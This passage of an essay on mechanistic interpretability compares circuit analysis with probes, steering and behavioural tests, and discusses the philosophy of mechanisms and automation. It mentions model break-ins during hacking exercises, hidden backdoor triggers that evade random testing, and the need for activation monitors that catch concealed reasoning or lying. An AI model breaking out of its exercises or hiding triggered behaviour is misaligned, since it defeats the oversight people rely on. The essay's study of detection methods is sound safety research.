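*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where researchers had developed attribution graphs. The team's main long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

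Lindsey argues that Anthropic needs interpretability now, to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how training will shape later models. Lindsey adds that models' written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to build monitors that read activations. Incidents such as the break-ins during hacking exercises have also increased the need for investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

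Lindsey's team is turning to activations partly because it expects black-box methods to get worse. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind instead advise starting with simple methods, which are often black-box, and no longer think that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous. The two teams agree that useful work on internals doesn't have to wait for a complete account of the mechanism.

Both decisions are good evidence that experienced circuit researchers don't expect complete reverse-engineering to solve their most urgent problems. They are weaker evidence about whether such reverse-engineering could eventually succeed, because a company facing incidents this year has reason to postpone even a promising ten-year project.

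### What philosophers count as a mechanism

Philosophers of science usually describe a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. The heart's valves and contractions, for example, are a mechanism for pumping blood. The heart also makes a sound, and explaining the sound would involve a different set of parts. So a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something, and it makes little sense to ask for the mechanism of a heart, or of a language model, without saying which phenomenon it should explain.

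Iwan Williams and colleagues apply this kind of philosophy to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). One of their examples is how to divide a network into parts. Researchers have tried neurons, attention heads, directions and autoencoder features. There may be several good divisions, each suited to a different purpose, though researchers have often hoped that one would turn out to be the network's real units. Attention heads are convenient for following how a name moves through a sentence, and directions for finding out whether a model treats a request as harmful.

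A researcher can accept several divisions and still reject some explanations. If two explanations predict different results for the same experiment, at least one of them is wrong.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they argue that a trained network contains implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They say a mechanistic explanation must concern the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace a causal process step by step, and make claims that an experiment could refute.

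These conditions are stricter than the ones Barez and colleagues use. Showing that a steering vector causes refusals satisfies the causal definition, but it identifies only one step in the process. Barez and colleagues themselves say that changing a behaviour supports a much weaker claim than precisely identifying its mechanism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state that the field's success depends on what they call explanatory optimism, roughly the assumption that people can understand the explanations networks contain. Nobody has shown that this holds for large models. A network could use concepts that no human has, and then even a faithful explanation might mean nothing to the people who need it.

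Even the definition of "circuit" remains unsettled. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to explain how circuits might compete and survive during training, and concluded that defining a circuit is the harder problem. The essay tentatively suggests looking for parts of the network that training selects together. If that works, researchers would need evidence from training just to identify a circuit's boundaries in the finished model.

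### Whether a full circuit account would make the other methods redundant

If researchers had a complete and correct account of every circuit in a model, and it was short enough to use, they could answer two of the five questions people ask about models: what information the model holds and which of it the model uses. Probes and steering would still be quicker for many purposes, but they would reveal nothing new.

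The account could also show that something is absent, which no method available now can do. Suppose a hidden trigger occurs in one prompt in 10,000. Testers would need about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Someone with a complete account could find the mechanism without ever seeing the trigger. But an account that left out this mechanism would still predict the model's behaviour correctly on 99.99% of prompts, so a high average score can't show that an account is complete.

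The circuit account seems less able to replace behavioural experiments. A model's behaviour over a long task depends on its users, its tools and the results it gets back, none of which are in the weights. Researchers could in principle derive the outcome by combining the circuit account with a description of these surroundings, but the simplest way to do that is to run the model. They would also need behavioural experiments, null models and new test data to check the account.

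The account could not show how the model came to be as it is. In the earlier model with one weight, training sets that weight to the average of the examples. Training on 2, 4 and 6 gives 4, and so does training on 4, 4 and 4, so somebody who knows the finished weight exactly can't tell which data produced it. The difference matters because leaving out the last example would give 3 in the first case and 4 in the second. In large networks too, different training histories can in principle lead to the same weights.

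A complete account of one model also would not cover the next one, or even the same model after further training. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests describe only a snapshot of a model if developers keep updating it after release. Circuit analysis has the same limitation, because it describes the model only as it was when it was analysed.

### Whether the other methods can do without circuits

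Researchers can often explain a behaviour well enough without identifying a circuit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin on what a language model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared the reasoning model's predictions with the original model's, token by token, on text the reasoning model had written. The predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders a step. When the original model had to continue from "Wait", it reconsidered the step fairly well.

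They therefore suspected that the original model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. At those points, they triggered backtracking with a steering vector. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The result supports the claim that training improved when the model backtracks, and they reached it without identifying which heads or neurons were responsible.

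Circuits have helped most where a simpler intervention gave an ambiguous answer. They helped Makelov and colleagues distinguish a direction that GPT-2 small uses from a misleading one, and tracing the connections between features helped Anthropic's researchers predict which features would steer a model. The progress measures for grokking also depended on knowing the algorithm the network had learned. None of these studies needed a complete account of a language model, which fits Nanda's position better than Gao's.

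Gao's warning about simple methods still applies. A probe can flag when a model seems to be lying, but if it depends on features of the texts it was trained on, it may fail silently on a new model. Anyone who relies on it has to keep testing it, and circuit analysis is one of the few ways to find out why it works.

### What automation changes

Circuit analysis has needed a lot of skilled labour, such as grouping the features in attribution graphs by hand. Barez and colleagues describe tools that now propose circuits, write descriptions of features and run the first tests of a hypothesis, although they still consider human judgement essential. Cammarata expects teams of AI agents to study neurons and circuits directly, running large-scale experiments. Automation will probably help circuit analysis the most, since labour has limited it more than it has limited prompting or probing.

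The next difficulty would be reading the results. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons. At ten seconds each, a person would need more than two working years to read a one-line description of every neuron. There are over a trillion possible interactions between pairs of neurons in different layers. Most of these are surely negligible, but a person can't check that. People would have to rely on an AI system that holds the full account and answers questions about it.

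*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both Nanda and Gao, goes further by proposing to train such a system directly. In its method, one network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another uses the list to answer questions about the model's behaviour. Training rewards correct predictions. Researchers would no longer have to find circuits by hand, but they would have to trust the answers, as they do with activation oracles.

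More computation also doesn't by itself settle which of several rival explanations is right. Mahale found that equally standard ways of analysing one task in GPT-2 small often led to different conclusions. An agent that runs one of these analyses on every behaviour of a large model could produce millions of circuits that all depend on the same arbitrary choices. It could also run the rival analyses and look for an experiment where they predict different results, which human researchers rarely have time to do.

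Automation also helps the other methods. AI agents have already found planted behaviours and the causes of odd answers by writing and editing prompts. If agents also make it practical to repeat small training runs with one thing changed, the study of training may gain as much from automation as circuit analysis does. An automated circuit analyst should have to pass the same known-answer tests as any other method, including those on clean models, before anyone relies on it.
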